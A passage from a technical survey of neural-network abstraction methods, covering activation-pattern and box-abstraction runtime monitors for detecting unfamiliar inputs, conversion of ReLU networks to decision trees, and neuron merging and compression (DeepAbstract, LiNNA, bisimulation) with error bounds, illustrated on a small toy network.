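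Finer words have two drawbacks. They double the number of variables in the decision diagram, and they make Hamming distance hard to interpret, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial. Interval 01 differs by two bits from its neighbour 10, but by only one bit from 11, which is farther away.

### Memory

Decision diagrams limit how many neurons a monitor can cover. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables, which means 200 neurons with one bit each or 100 with two. Henzinger and colleagues built the Boolean monitor to compare it with their own. It worked on the 40-neuron layer of the digit network, but building it for the 84-neuron layer of the traffic-sign network ran out of memory on their 8 GB laptop. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, repeat the 84-neuron figure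 when they explain why they prefer boxes, but they don't describe a test of their own, so the figure rests on a single observation.

The two accounts are compatible because a diagram's size depends on more than the number of variables. A diagram over 200 neurons can be manageable while another over 84 is too large.

Henzinger and colleagues also describe lookups as slow. On the digit network, the Boolean monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Their box monitor took 8 seconds to build and 2 to check them, and it covered four layers instead of one. But the Boolean monitor's checks took under two milliseconds per image, so building the diagram in memory looks like the more serious obstacle.

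The usual solution is to monitor fewer neurons. Cheng and colleagues rank neurons by how much a small change in each would alter the predicted class's score, as measured by the partial derivative. If the monitored layer comes directly before an output layer with no activation function, this derivative is the weight connecting the neuron to the class. They used this ranking to choose 21 of the 84 neurons in the traffic-sign network. The monitor accepts any value for the neurons left out.

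A large weight doesn't guarantee that a neuron's bit is informative. In the toy network, both neurons have an output weight of 1, so they tie in the ranking. A monitor of h1 alone would store {1} for class A and {0, 1} for class B, and would still give a warning on (3, 0.1). A monitor of h2 alone would store {1} for both classes and would accept that input.

Some later detectors avoid the diagram by storing the words in an array.

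### Complete patterns as a decision tree

A monitor uses a pattern only to decide whether an input looks familiar, but one can also reconstruct the network's calculation from the states of all its neurons. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that uses these states to turn a ReLU network into a decision tree with the same outputs.

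Each level of the tree corresponds to one neuron and tests whether its weighted sum is positive. For the toy network, the first test is whether −0.2 x1 + 0.8 x2 is above 0, and the second is whether 0.3 x1 + 0.6 x2 is. The tree's four end points, its leaves, hold the four formulas for the score. In a deeper network, the test for a neuron in a later layer depends on the branch, because the neurons already tested determine which earlier values reach it.

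The leaf gives an exact explanation of an individual answer. For (3, 0.1), the pattern is 01 and the score is 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.6. The first input contributes 0.9 and the second only 0.06, so the network answers A almost entirely because x1 is large. For the ordinary class A input (0.5, 0.5), the contributions are 0.05 and 0.7, so x2 accounts for the answer. The two inputs receive the same class for different reasons, which can be seen from their patterns but not from the class label. Monke and colleagues checked such explanations on functions with a known answer. For a network trained to compute the absolute value of x, they recovered the correct slopes of −1 below zero and 1 above it.

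But a complete tree is no smaller than the network. Each additional neuron doubles the number of possible branches. Most of the networks that Monke and colleagues used to test their explanations had 12 hidden neurons, which allow 4,096 branches. Their largest had 96, which allow about 8 × 10^28.

Many of these patterns may never occur. Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing exactly how many do occur is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

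Hanin and Rolnick give a more encouraging estimate for typical networks. The maximum number of patterns grows exponentially with depth, but they prove that the average number per unit volume of input space, over randomly chosen weights and biases, is at most

(T × N)^n / n!

where N is the number of neurons, n is the number of inputs, and T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. The bound applies when N is at least n. In experiments with MNIST, they counted patterns on two-dimensional slices of the input space and found about N²/2 before training, with little change afterwards. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is 1,800 patterns, against more than 10^18 possible lists of bits.

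The estimate is less helpful for images because the input dimension n appears as an exponent, and even an MNIST image has 784 pixels. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2^N, the number of all possible on/off patterns, so it doesn't exclude any. A low count of patterns on a flat slice of the input space doesn't imply a low count in the whole space.

RENTT avoids the problem by building only the branches that the data reach. Monke and colleagues compared it with an earlier conversion algorithm on three small classification data sets. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while the earlier algorithm's grew as that number to the power of about 19. Memory remains a constraint, as they extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need 31 to 630 GB. The trees are also too complex to read directly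 because every test combines several inputs, so Monke and colleagues summarise the trees by how much each input contributes.

The pruned tree is a real abstraction, and it behaves differently from a model fitted to the data. For the toy network, it keeps the leaves for 11 and 01, which the nine inputs reach six and three times. Such counts can indicate where a network has had little training data. The tree also gives the correct score on (3, 0.1), although that input lies far from the nine, because each formula is exact for every input that produces its pattern. Some verification methods rely on this exactness in their proofs. The input (−1, 0) produces the pattern 10, for which the tree has no branch. To score it, a program would have to calculate the missing formula from the original network. Monke and colleagues note that the network would therefore have to stay in memory alongside the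 tree.

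## Box abstraction: recording the range of each neuron

Box abstraction records a lower and an upper bound for each neuron instead of a single bit. Its supporters hold that the size of a neuron's value helps to show whether an input is familiar, and that two numbers per neuron keep some of that information with little overhead. Bounds also work with any activation function, because even a neuron that never outputs exactly zero, and so has no natural "off" state, has a smallest and a largest recorded value. According to Cheng and colleagues, two groups developed the idea independently at about the same time, one of them while trying to verify networks that process images. Later monitors mostly build on the other group's version, the 2019 monitor of Henzinger and colleagues.

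### From activation vectors to boxes

Henzinger and colleagues build the monitor after training, one class at a time.

1. As for the Boolean monitor, they collect what the class's correctly classified training inputs produce in a layer close to the output, but they keep the full activation vectors.
2. They divide these vectors into clusters with k-means. Since k-means needs to know the number of clusters in advance, the program tries one, then two, and so on. It stops when another cluster would reduce the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres by less than a chosen fraction τ.
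3. They draw the tightest possible box around each cluster. Its bounds for each neuron are the smallest and largest values in the cluster.

The monitor accepts the network's answer on a new input if the input's vector lies in one of the boxes for the predicted class, and otherwise gives a warning.

Building a box from m vectors in a layer of d neurons takes on the order of dm operations, because the program reads each value once. Testing a vector against the box takes on the order of d operations. A box consists of 2d bounds however many vectors went into it, and the program can widen the bounds for new data without rereading the old data.

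Clustering is the slowest step in building a box monitor. On MNIST it took 159 seconds, while drawing the boxes took less than 8. Henzinger and colleagues compare 8 seconds for the box monitor with 48 for the Boolean monitor, but the 8 seconds appear to exclude clustering. The box monitor's advantages are therefore faster checks and the ability to cover more neurons, not a shorter build time.

With one cluster per class, the toy network has these two boxes:

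- Class A: h1 from 0.30 to 0.52 and h2 from 0.45 to 0.51
- Class B: h1 from 0 to 0.04 and h2 from 0.27 to 0.39

The input (0.3, 0.9) produces the vector (0.66, 0.63), and the network assigns it to class A. Both neurons are on, as they are for every recorded class A input, so the Boolean monitor accepts the input. The box monitor gives a warning because both values are above their upper bounds.

The input (0.3, 0.5) produces (0.34, 0.39), which the network also assigns to class A. The value of h1 is within its bounds, but h2 is 0.06 below its lower bound, so the box monitor warns again. This may well be a false alarm, since the input is close to the recorded class A input (0.4, 0.6).

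One remedy is to enlarge the boxes. The class A box has its centre at (0.41, 0.48) and extends 0.11 from it in h1 and 0.03 in h2. It would have to be three times as large in each dimension to contain the ordinary input, (0.34, 0.39), and five times as large to contain the extreme one, (0.66, 0.63). A box enlarged by any factor between three and five therefore accepts the first and rejects the second. A designer with only the nine original inputs could not know this and would need more data to choose the factor.

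### What the monitor guarantees

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions. The first, the usual guarantee of full enclosure, is that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it.

The second concerns a converged abstraction, meaning one that no further input of a known class would enlarge. If the abstraction has converged, the monitor accepts every correct answer, so any input that causes a warning does not belong to the predicted class. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since convergence means that no input of a known class falls outside the boxes. No finite data set can prove convergence, although a single false alarm is enough to disprove it. For example, if (0.3, 0.5) really belongs to class A, the class A box has not converged.

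Neither proposition guarantees that the monitor will detect anything. The monitor misses an unfamiliar input whose vector falls inside a box, and Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of detector alongside the monitor for such cases.

A rough calculation shows how much data convergence might require. Suppose that a class has a single box, and that the m recorded vectors and a new one are all random draws from the same source. On any one neuron, the new vector exceeds all m recorded values with a probability of at most 1/(m + 1), and falls below them all with a probability of at most the same. The box has 2d bounds, so

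probability of a false warning ≤ 2d / (m + 1)

The limit is 1.3% for a 40-neuron layer and MNIST's roughly 6,000 training images per digit. It is 18% for an 84-neuron layer and the roughly 900 images per class in the German traffic-sign data. For the toy network's class A, with two neurons and four vectors, it is 80%, so the warning on (0.3, 0.5) is unsurprising. The true rate can be much lower than the limit because neurons often reach their extremes together. It can also be higher, because clustering divides the data among several boxes and networks tend to fit their training images more closely than new ones.

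### Tests on classes the network has never seen

To test the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and treated the remaining classes as novel. They used MNIST, the traffic signs, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), and varied the number of known classes, starting at two.

The main alternative to box abstraction was the softmax score. Softmax turns a network's output scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which many people read as probabilities. A simple detector rejects any input whose highest softmax number is below a threshold, but networks often give high numbers to inputs that belong to none of their classes. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 clothing pictures to a network trained on digits, and it assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability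 of at least 0.95. The toy network has the same problem. If class A gets the score s and class B the score 0, softmax gives class A a probability of 0.67 on the extreme input (0.3, 0.9), which is higher than on any of the four ordinary class A inputs.

Henzinger and colleagues found that the softmax detector performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, even with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. They also point out that this detector is a special case of their own method, in which a box on the output layer bounds only the predicted class's value, between the threshold and 1.

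To imitate a converged abstraction, they then widened the boxes with the test images of the known classes. False warnings necessarily disappeared, because they tested the monitor on the same images. The monitor often still caught almost as many novel images as before, which suggests that boxes wide enough for all the familiar test images still leave out many unfamiliar ones. On MNIST with five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove every false warning. With fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes for traffic signs did not converge well, so the researchers used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

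Watching several layers helped in some cases. The monitor then accepted an input only if its neuron values fell within a box at every watched layer. This produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. The last hidden layer alone was good enough when the network had been trained on many of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, no single layer did as well as the combination.

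These results need careful interpretation because Henzinger and colleagues count any warning about a wrong answer as a success. Wu and colleagues object that this mixes two abilities, recognising new classes and catching mistakes on known ones.

The developers' next study, *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020), was less favourable to plain boxes and replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. For each neuron, the monitor divides the difference between the neuron's value and the cluster centre by the radius of the cluster's box in that neuron's dimension. The largest result over all neurons is the distance to the cluster. The monitor gives a warning if the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class is above a threshold, which starts at 1 and rises when too many warnings turn out to be false.

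In the toy network, (0.34, 0.39) is at distance 3 from class A and (0.66, 0.63) is at distance 5, so a person who receives both warnings can see that the second is more serious. However, a cluster's centre is the average of its vectors, which may not be the middle of its box. The recorded vector (0.52, 0.48) is 0.12 from the average in h1, while the radius is 0.11, so its distance is 1.09. With the threshold at 1, the monitor would warn about one of its own training inputs, so the first proposition no longer holds.

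Lukina and colleagues compared the monitors on image streams in which about half the classes were initially new to the network. After each warning, a person supplied the correct label, and the network gradually learned the new classes. The table shows the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Data set | Box | Softmax below 0.9 | Scaled distance |
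|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| EMNIST | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Plain boxes did better than softmax on only two of the five data sets, and only slightly better on EMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, their warnings were correct barely more often than random warnings, which were correct 50% of the time. The scaled distance did best on four data sets, but part of its lead came from its adjustable threshold, which the other monitors lacked. The figures also don't show how many novel images each monitor missed.

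Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) reported worse results from an independent test in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They compared a box monitor with two other detectors on 79 data sets that included new classes, noise, bad weather and deliberate attacks. With traffic signs or CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a different data set as the novel one, the box monitor missed only 9% to 16% of the novel images, but it also rejected 61% to 79% of the familiar ones. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial snow, it rejected every image, familiar or not. They concluded that none of the three monitors was more accurate than a random one.

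That conclusion applies only loosely to the original method. Ferreira and colleagues reduced each activation vector to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, whereas Henzinger and colleagues bound every neuron in the layer and use two dimensions only for their illustrations. Still, false alarms are the main weakness in both the benchmark and the table above.

### Balls and octagons

A box treats each neuron separately, so it can't record that two neurons tend to rise together. Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons on MNIST. A ball contains every vector within a fixed distance of a centre. An octagon is a box with extra limits on the sum and difference of each pair of neurons.

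A ball has the same radius in every direction, but some neurons vary more than others. For the toy network's class A, a ball around the average vector needs a radius of 0.12 to reach (0.52, 0.48). This ball allows h2 to range from 0.36 to 0.60, four times the width of the recorded range. The extra room happens to be useful here, because the ball accepts (0.34, 0.39). However, Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective in a layer with many neurons.

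The octagon can raise a false alarm where the box does not. In the four class A vectors, h1 − h2 lies between −0.15 and 0.04. The input (0.6, 0.53) produces roughly (0.30, 0.50), which is just inside the box, but the octagon rejects it because the difference is −0.19. An octagon can detect more novel inputs than a box, but it can also raise more false alarms. It also stores on the order of d² numbers and needs on the order of d² operations per test.

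Boxes at four layers detected more novelties than octagons at one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This favours boxes in practice, since boxes could be computed at many layers in the time octagons take at one. But the comparison doesn't show that a box is the better shape for a given layer. Wu and colleagues also considered more complex shapes, such as general polyhedra, and settled on boxes after weighing the trade-offs.

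### Empty space and the "uncertain" verdict

A box drawn around scattered vectors may be mostly empty, with the vectors near its edges. The monitor then accepts many inputs that resemble nothing in the data. Clustering removes some of this empty space, but Henzinger and colleagues give little guidance on how many clusters to use. On the four class A vectors of the toy network, their stopping rule would produce far too many. The best split into two clusters reduces the total squared distance by 72%, a third cluster reduces what remains by 91%, and a fourth removes the rest. With τ at 0.07, the value they used for three data sets, each vector would get its own box of zero size, and the monitor would reject almost every new input.

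Wu and colleagues measure the empty space using what they call boxes with a resolution. They draw one large box around all m vectors and divide each side into m equal parts, which cuts the box into cells. The clustering coverage is the share of cells that the small boxes touch. For the nine toy vectors, the large box has 9 × 9 = 81 cells. The class A box touches 12 and the class B box touches 5, so the coverage is 17/81, or 21%. The two small boxes exclude the other 79% of the large box. A real layer has far too many cells to count one by one, so the program calculates upper and lower limits on the coverage from the boxes' bounds. In their experiments, the two limits differed by less than 0.1%.

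Their other addition is a record of the network's mistakes. For each class, the monitor keeps one set of boxes for inputs that the network correctly assigned to the class and another for inputs that it wrongly assigned to it. A new vector then gets one of three verdicts:

- "Accept" if it lies only in a box of correct answers
- "Uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds
- "Reject" if it lies in no box of correct answers

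The record of mistakes only changes some acceptances to "uncertain". It never causes a rejection, because a vector outside the boxes of correct answers is rejected anyway.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which four inputs correctly assigned to class 1 form two distant pairs, with two inputs wrongly assigned to that class between the pairs. A single box around the four correct vectors would contain both mistakes, so the monitor would label that region uncertain. With one box per pair, the mistakes fall in the gap between the boxes, and the monitor rejects new inputs that land there. Many uncertain results are therefore a sign that the boxes are too large. If smaller boxes don't help, the network may not separate the classes well at that layer.

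In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 clothing pictures. At the output layer, the monitors rejected very few digits but accepted many clothing pictures. Lowering τ made them reject more of the clothing, and for most digits it did not reduce correct acceptances until τ fell below about 0.1. In most cases a small τ also eliminated the uncertain verdicts. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, changing τ made no difference.

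Wu and colleagues recommend a separate τ for each class, which gave better results than one value for all. Some of this gain is automatic if the same images are used for tuning and testing, because separate values can always do at least as well as a shared one. Tuning for detection also requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the monitor may later receive inputs of another kind. The best layer also varied, from the output layer for digits to, usually, the fourth from last for a network trained on clothing, and they know of no rule that predicts it.

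The false alarms of Henzinger and colleagues' monitor and the missed clothing pictures here come from the same trade-off, since smaller boxes miss fewer unfamiliar inputs but raise more false alarms. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* reduces the problem by counting how many bounds a vector breaks. Other methods keep the hard boundary and apply it to new kinds of network. *BAM* (2024) uses boxes with object detectors, for which rival methods often require changes to the network's design and training. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) attaches boxes to the small set of weights added to a language model during fine-tuning, to filter out questions outside the model's specialist subject.

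## Clustering neurons that behave alike on data

Engineers often build networks with more neurons than the task requires, partly because modern training methods limit the harm that extra neurons once caused. After training, several neurons may do nearly the same job. Researchers who cluster neurons want to remove this redundancy by letting neurons with similar values on realistic inputs share one representative. They hold that the smaller network should behave like the original on those inputs.

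### One neuron per cluster

*DeepAbstract*, the 2020 method that clusters neurons with k-means, works in four steps:

1. It runs a data set through the network and lists each neuron's values, one for each input.
2. In each hidden layer, k-means divides these lists into a chosen number of clusters.
3. In each cluster, the program keeps the neuron whose list is closest to the cluster's centre and deletes the rest.
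4. It adds the deleted neurons' outgoing weights to those of the neuron it kept, whose incoming weights stay the same.

If the neurons in each cluster had identical values on every input in the data set, the smaller network would give the same outputs as the original on that data. In practice, clustered neurons are only similar, so the outputs change a little.

To choose the number of clusters, a designer sets a minimum accuracy for the smaller network. The program then searches each hidden layer, from first to last, for the smallest number of clusters that keeps accuracy above this minimum. It uses a binary search, which is reliable only if fewer clusters always mean lower accuracy. This isn't always true, so the program may miss the smallest acceptable network.

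In the toy network, both hidden neurons have an outgoing weight of 1, so after a merge the remaining neuron has a weight of 2. Keeping h1 gives the score s = 2 h1 − 0.6. The input (0.5, 0.5) then scores 0 and changes from class A to class B, while the other eight inputs keep their labels. Keeping h2 gives s = 2 h2 − 0.6, which moves two inputs, (0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2), from class B to class A. h1 is therefore the better representative, but k-means does not favour it, because two neurons are always equally far from their common centre. With a minimum accuracy of 90%, the program would reject both merges.

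The developers tested the method on networks that recognise MNIST digits and allowed each network to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. The table shows the results for networks with six hidden layers.

| Neurons per layer | Neurons removed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 30.2% | 0.10 |
| 300 | 39.9% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 61.7% | 0.01 |

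The pattern supports the idea that wide networks contain many redundant neurons. In another test, the last three hidden layers shrank to about 30 neurons each, whether they started with 50 or 500. Extra depth made less difference. With 100 neurons per layer, the method removed 13% to 21% of neurons from networks with three to six hidden layers.

These were small networks with an easy task. The developers did not test the method on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that verification researchers often use as a benchmark. They said those networks are very compact and the training data the method needs are hard to obtain.

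### Error bounds and proofs

The merged network comes with a limit on how far its values can differ from the original's on the recorded inputs. For each layer ℓ,

|e(ℓ + 1)| ≤ |W(ℓ) e(ℓ)| + ε(ℓ + 1)

Here e(ℓ) lists the differences between the two networks' values in layer ℓ, and W(ℓ) contains the weights from that layer to the next. For each neuron in layer ℓ + 1, ε(ℓ + 1) lists its distance from its representative. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values over all recorded inputs. A merge therefore adds an error in its own layer, and the weights carry that error into later layers.

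In the toy network, h1 and h2 are 0.725 apart by this measure. The deleted neuron had an outgoing weight of 1, so the score can change by at most 0.725. The largest actual change is 0.39, on the input (0.9, 0.2). The limit is loose because the distance adds up the differences on all nine inputs, and adding inputs can only increase it.

A second formula covers small changes to a recorded input:

|e_total| ≤ |W′(L) … W′(1) δ| + |e(L)|

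The first term multiplies δ, the list of changes to the input, by the abstract network's weights W′ in every layer. The second is the output error from merging. With signed weights, this formula can give a limit that is too small. Before any merge, the toy network's weights multiply to 0.1 for x1, so the formula gives a limit of 0.01 on the change in score when x1 rises by 0.1. At (0.8, 0.1) the score changes by 0.03, because h1 is off and its negative weight no longer offsets the positive weight of h2. Using the absolute values of the weights corrects the formula and gives a limit of 0.05.

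The developers say that the second bound may be too coarse to be useful, and they propose another way to transfer a proof to the original network. A verifier called DeepPoly first calculates lower and upper bounds for each neuron in the abstract network over a small region around an input. The program then widens these bounds to allow for the merged neurons. The upper bound for a neuron in the next layer, before ReLU, is

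W⁺(u + ε) + W⁻(l − ε) + b

where u and l are the widened upper and lower bounds from the previous layer, W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative weights, and b is the bias. The formula for the lower bound swaps u + ε and l − ε. If the correct class still has the highest score after this widening, the program treats the original network as robust in that region.

The toy network shows how much precision this can lose. When x1 is between 0.6 and 0.9 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.2, h1 is at most 0.04. The merged network that keeps h1 therefore scores at most 2 × 0.04 − 0.6 = −0.52 and assigns the whole rectangle to class B. Widening the bound by 0.725 raises the maximum score to 2 × 0.765 − 0.6 = 0.93, so the proof fails, even though the original network also assigns the whole rectangle to class B.

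The widening also depends on the data, because ε measures how far apart the neurons are only on recorded inputs. The region contains other inputs, on which they can differ by more than ε. On (3, 0.1), for example, h1 and h2 differ by 0.96.

In the main test of this procedure, DeepPoly alone took 48 minutes to prove a network with six layers of 300 neurons robust around 197 of 200 images. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the whole procedure took 36 minutes and transferred proofs for 195 images. It transferred proofs for only 63 images with 18.1% removed, and for none with 19.4% removed. Even at 19.4%, DeepPoly could prove the abstract network itself robust around 196 images. Merging had removed 39.9% of the neurons from a network of this size with almost no loss of accuracy, so many more neurons can be merged before accuracy drops than before the proofs stop transferring.

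Another option is to use the abstract network in place of the original, so no transfer is needed. DeepPoly did not finish within an hour on the network with 1,000 neurons per layer, but took less than 21 minutes on the abstract network.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

A cluster's representative can replace only neurons whose values are close to its own. If one neuron always has twice the value of another, one of them is redundant, but k-means may put them in different clusters. LiNNA, the tool that Chau and colleagues introduced in 2023, can use such relationships because it replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of other neurons in the same layer. The neurons it keeps form the basis, and each can help replace many others.

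LiNNA has two ways to choose the basis. The greedy method repeatedly tests every neuron in every layer and removes the one that the others can best reproduce. The faster method keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the data, on the assumption that these neurons carry the most information.

The program then calculates the coefficients, usually by orthogonal projection, which minimises the sum of squared errors:

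α = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

The columns of A contain the values of the basis neurons, z contains those of the neuron to remove, and α contains the coefficients. Finally, the program multiplies the removed neuron's outgoing weights by these coefficients and adds the results to the basis neurons' outgoing weights.

In the toy network, h1 varies about five times as much as h2, so the faster method keeps h1. The single coefficient is the sum of h1 × h2 over the nine inputs, divided by the sum of h1², or 0.789/0.667 = 1.18. The new score is s = 2.18 h1 − 0.6, which gives all nine inputs their original labels.

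The distance between h2 and its replacement has fallen only from 0.725 to 0.71. h1 is 0 on three class B inputs, so no multiple of it can match h2 there. The abstraction also assigns (3, 0.1) to class B, while the original network assigns it to class A.

Adding a constant would help much more, reducing the largest error on the nine inputs from 0.39 to 0.07. The best replacement for h2 would then be about 0.39 h1 + 0.32, with the constant added to the next layer's bias. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related idea to decide which neurons to merge, subtracting each neuron's average value before comparing two neurons. By this measure, h1 and h2 have a similarity of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. But the method also requires the neurons to be on and off for mostly the same inputs, and h1 and h2 differ in this on three of the nine.

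Chau and colleagues prove that, on the recorded inputs, the outputs of LiNNA's abstraction and the original network differ by at most

b(1 − a^(L−1)) / (1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε

Here L is the number of layers, including the input and output layers, and λ is an upper bound on how fast the activation function can change (1 for ReLU). ‖W‖ measures the size of the largest weight matrix, η measures the size of the weights that the replacements add, and ε is the largest error from replacing a neuron on the recorded inputs.

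For the toy network with h2 replaced by 1.18 h1, L is 3, ‖W‖ is 1.4 (the largest column sum of absolute weights), η is 1.18 and ε is 0.39. The limit is about 1.96, five times the largest actual change in the score. When a is above 1, as it is here, the limit grows exponentially with depth.

Chau and colleagues say the bound is not yet practical, but the errors in their experiments were much smaller than the bound. A few replacements had larger errors on test images than on any training image, but typical test errors were far below the training maximum.

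LiNNA can also restore neurons when the abstraction and the original give an input different labels. One method restores the neuron whose replacement has the largest error on that input, and another also accounts for how the neuron affects the output. A third, called look-ahead, tries restoring each neuron and keeps the one that helps most. On digit networks that had lost half their neurons, look-ahead usually restored only one or two neurons to make the labels match, but took about four seconds per image. The simplest method took less than a second but restored more neurons.

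For one network with five layers of 100 neurons, removing too many neurons and then restoring some with the simplest method gave better accuracy than removing the right number at once. Chau and colleagues suggest this is because refinement can focus on the inputs at hand.

### Comparing behaviour with comparing weights

Bisimilar neurons have the same incoming weights, bias and activation function, so they can be merged without using any data. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) extends this idea to whole networks by adding up the weights each neuron receives from merged neurons. For example, suppose two neurons that always have equal values have been merged. If one neuron in the next layer receives weights of 1 and 3 from the pair and another receives 2 and 2, both totals are 4, so these two neurons also match if their other incoming weights, biases and activation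 functions do. The algorithm starts with large groups of neurons in each layer and splits them until all the neurons in each group match. The reduced network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input.

Trained networks rarely contain such exact matches. Mohr (2025), who co-developed DeepAbstract and LiNNA, reports in the thesis *Safer AI via Exploiting the Structure of Learned Systems* that in experiments, removing even one neuron that contributed to the output changed the network's function.

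Prabhakar therefore also allows the biases and summed weights to differ by up to δ, and bounds the resulting error. This bound requires a limit on how fast the whole network's output can change, which is hard to calculate. LiNNA's bound doesn't need this limit, but it covers only the recorded inputs. In the toy network, merging h1 and h2 requires a tolerance of 0.5, which permits the same two merges as clustering did.

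Chau and colleagues compared the methods on digit networks. They wrote their own implementation of bisimulation because none existed. Mohr later summarised how many neurons each method could remove without a significant loss of accuracy. The table combines these figures with the median running times for networks with 100 neurons per layer.

| Method | What it compares | Neurons removed | Time, 3 hidden layers | Time, 7 hidden layers |
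|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiNNA, greedy | Activations | Up to 60% | 56 s | 230 s |
| LiNNA, by variance | Activations | Up to 60% | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| *DeepAbstract* | Activations | About 40% | 187 s | 2,419 s |
| Bisimulation | Weights | About 30% | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |

The times for *DeepAbstract* are much longer than the 14 to 214 seconds that its developers reported in 2020, perhaps because the later comparison required particular network sizes. LiNNA did better on wider networks. With at least 400 neurons per layer, it could remove 80% of them without a significant loss of accuracy, while bisimulation could remove 55%. Accuracy stayed stable up to a 60% reduction on digits and clothing, but not on CIFAR-10 photographs.

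LiNNA's advantage could come from its use of activations or from its weighted sums. To separate the two, Chau and colleagues also ran LiNNA using only weights, without activations. This version did worse than bisimulation when removing few neurons and better when removing many. Both methods that used activations did better than both that used weights, which suggests that the choice between activations and weights matters most.

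The test favoured activation-based methods in two ways. First, it measured accuracy on images similar to the recorded ones, which these methods try to preserve, and did not account for guarantees that cover other inputs. Second, the bisimulation program, as Chau and colleagues describe it, compares incoming weights one by one, so it could miss matches that Prabhakar's definition allows, such as weights of 1 and 3 with weights of 2 and 2.

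More recent results are less favourable to clustering by activations. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) studies networks that use an S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU. It uses activations to calculate the weights of each merged neuron, but finds that weights still work well for choosing the clusters. When the inputs were random numbers, clustering by activations lost more accuracy than clustering by weights. A method that relies on activations therefore needs data that resemble the inputs the network will receive.

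### Why pruning usually doesn't count

Pruned and distilled networks usually don't count as abstractions because they lack a formal link to the original, such as a limit on how much the outputs differ. Some compression methods do provide such a link. *Neuron Merging* (2020) compensates for pruned neurons by adjusting the next layer's weights, much as the clustering methods do. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021) is even closer to LiNNA because it keeps some of a layer's neurons and approximates the others as weighted sums of the kept ones, within a chosen error.

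*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) goes further and leaves the output unchanged. Its algorithm removes neurons that are always off, and merges neurons that are always on when some are exact combinations of others. In the toy network, if x1 is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted sum of h1 never exceeds 0, so deleting h1 doesn't change any score on those inputs.

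Researchers can also establish a formal link between the original and compressed networks after compression. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) combines the two networks into one that computes the difference between their outputs. A verifier then calculates an upper bound on this difference over all permitted inputs. If the compressed network's outputs stay farther than this bound from every unsafe output, the original network is also safe.

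They tested the idea on 27 ACAS Xu networks, compressing each from six hidden layers of 50 neurons to two hidden layers of 10. The compressed networks were enough to prove 18 of the originals safe. Of the other nine, six were safe and three were unsafe, but the limits were too loose to tell which were which.

Checking a compressed network took at most 1.3 seconds, compared with up to 504 seconds for an original. But the nine undecided networks accounted for about 80% of the original checking time, so checking them again reduces the overall saving to about a fifth. The reported times also appear to exclude calculating the limit, which requires the verifier to analyse a joined network larger than the original.

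## Merging neurons so that the result holds for every input

Xiang and Shao compress a network first and then calculate how far its outputs can stray from the original's. Other researchers design each merge so that a proof about the smaller network also applies to the original on every permitted input, because they consider the smaller network useless for safety claims otherwise. Merging neurons because they behave alike on recorded data, as *DeepAbstract* does, can't ensure that the proof carries over. These researchers instead choose the merged neuron's weights so that the error can never make an unsafe network appear safe.

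### Merging so that the output can only rise

Elboher and colleagues' 2019 method applies to ReLU networks with one output and to rules of the form "the output never exceeds c". A few extra neurons can convert many other rules into this form. In the toy network, "every input in this region belongs to class B" means the score never exceeds 0 there.

The merged network's output must never fall below the original's. Because raising a neuron's value can lower the output, the program must first sort the hidden neurons in two ways:

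- By the sign of their outgoing weights, which must be all positive or all negative.
- By their effect on the output. Raising an "inc" neuron raises the output, and raising a "dec" neuron lowers it.

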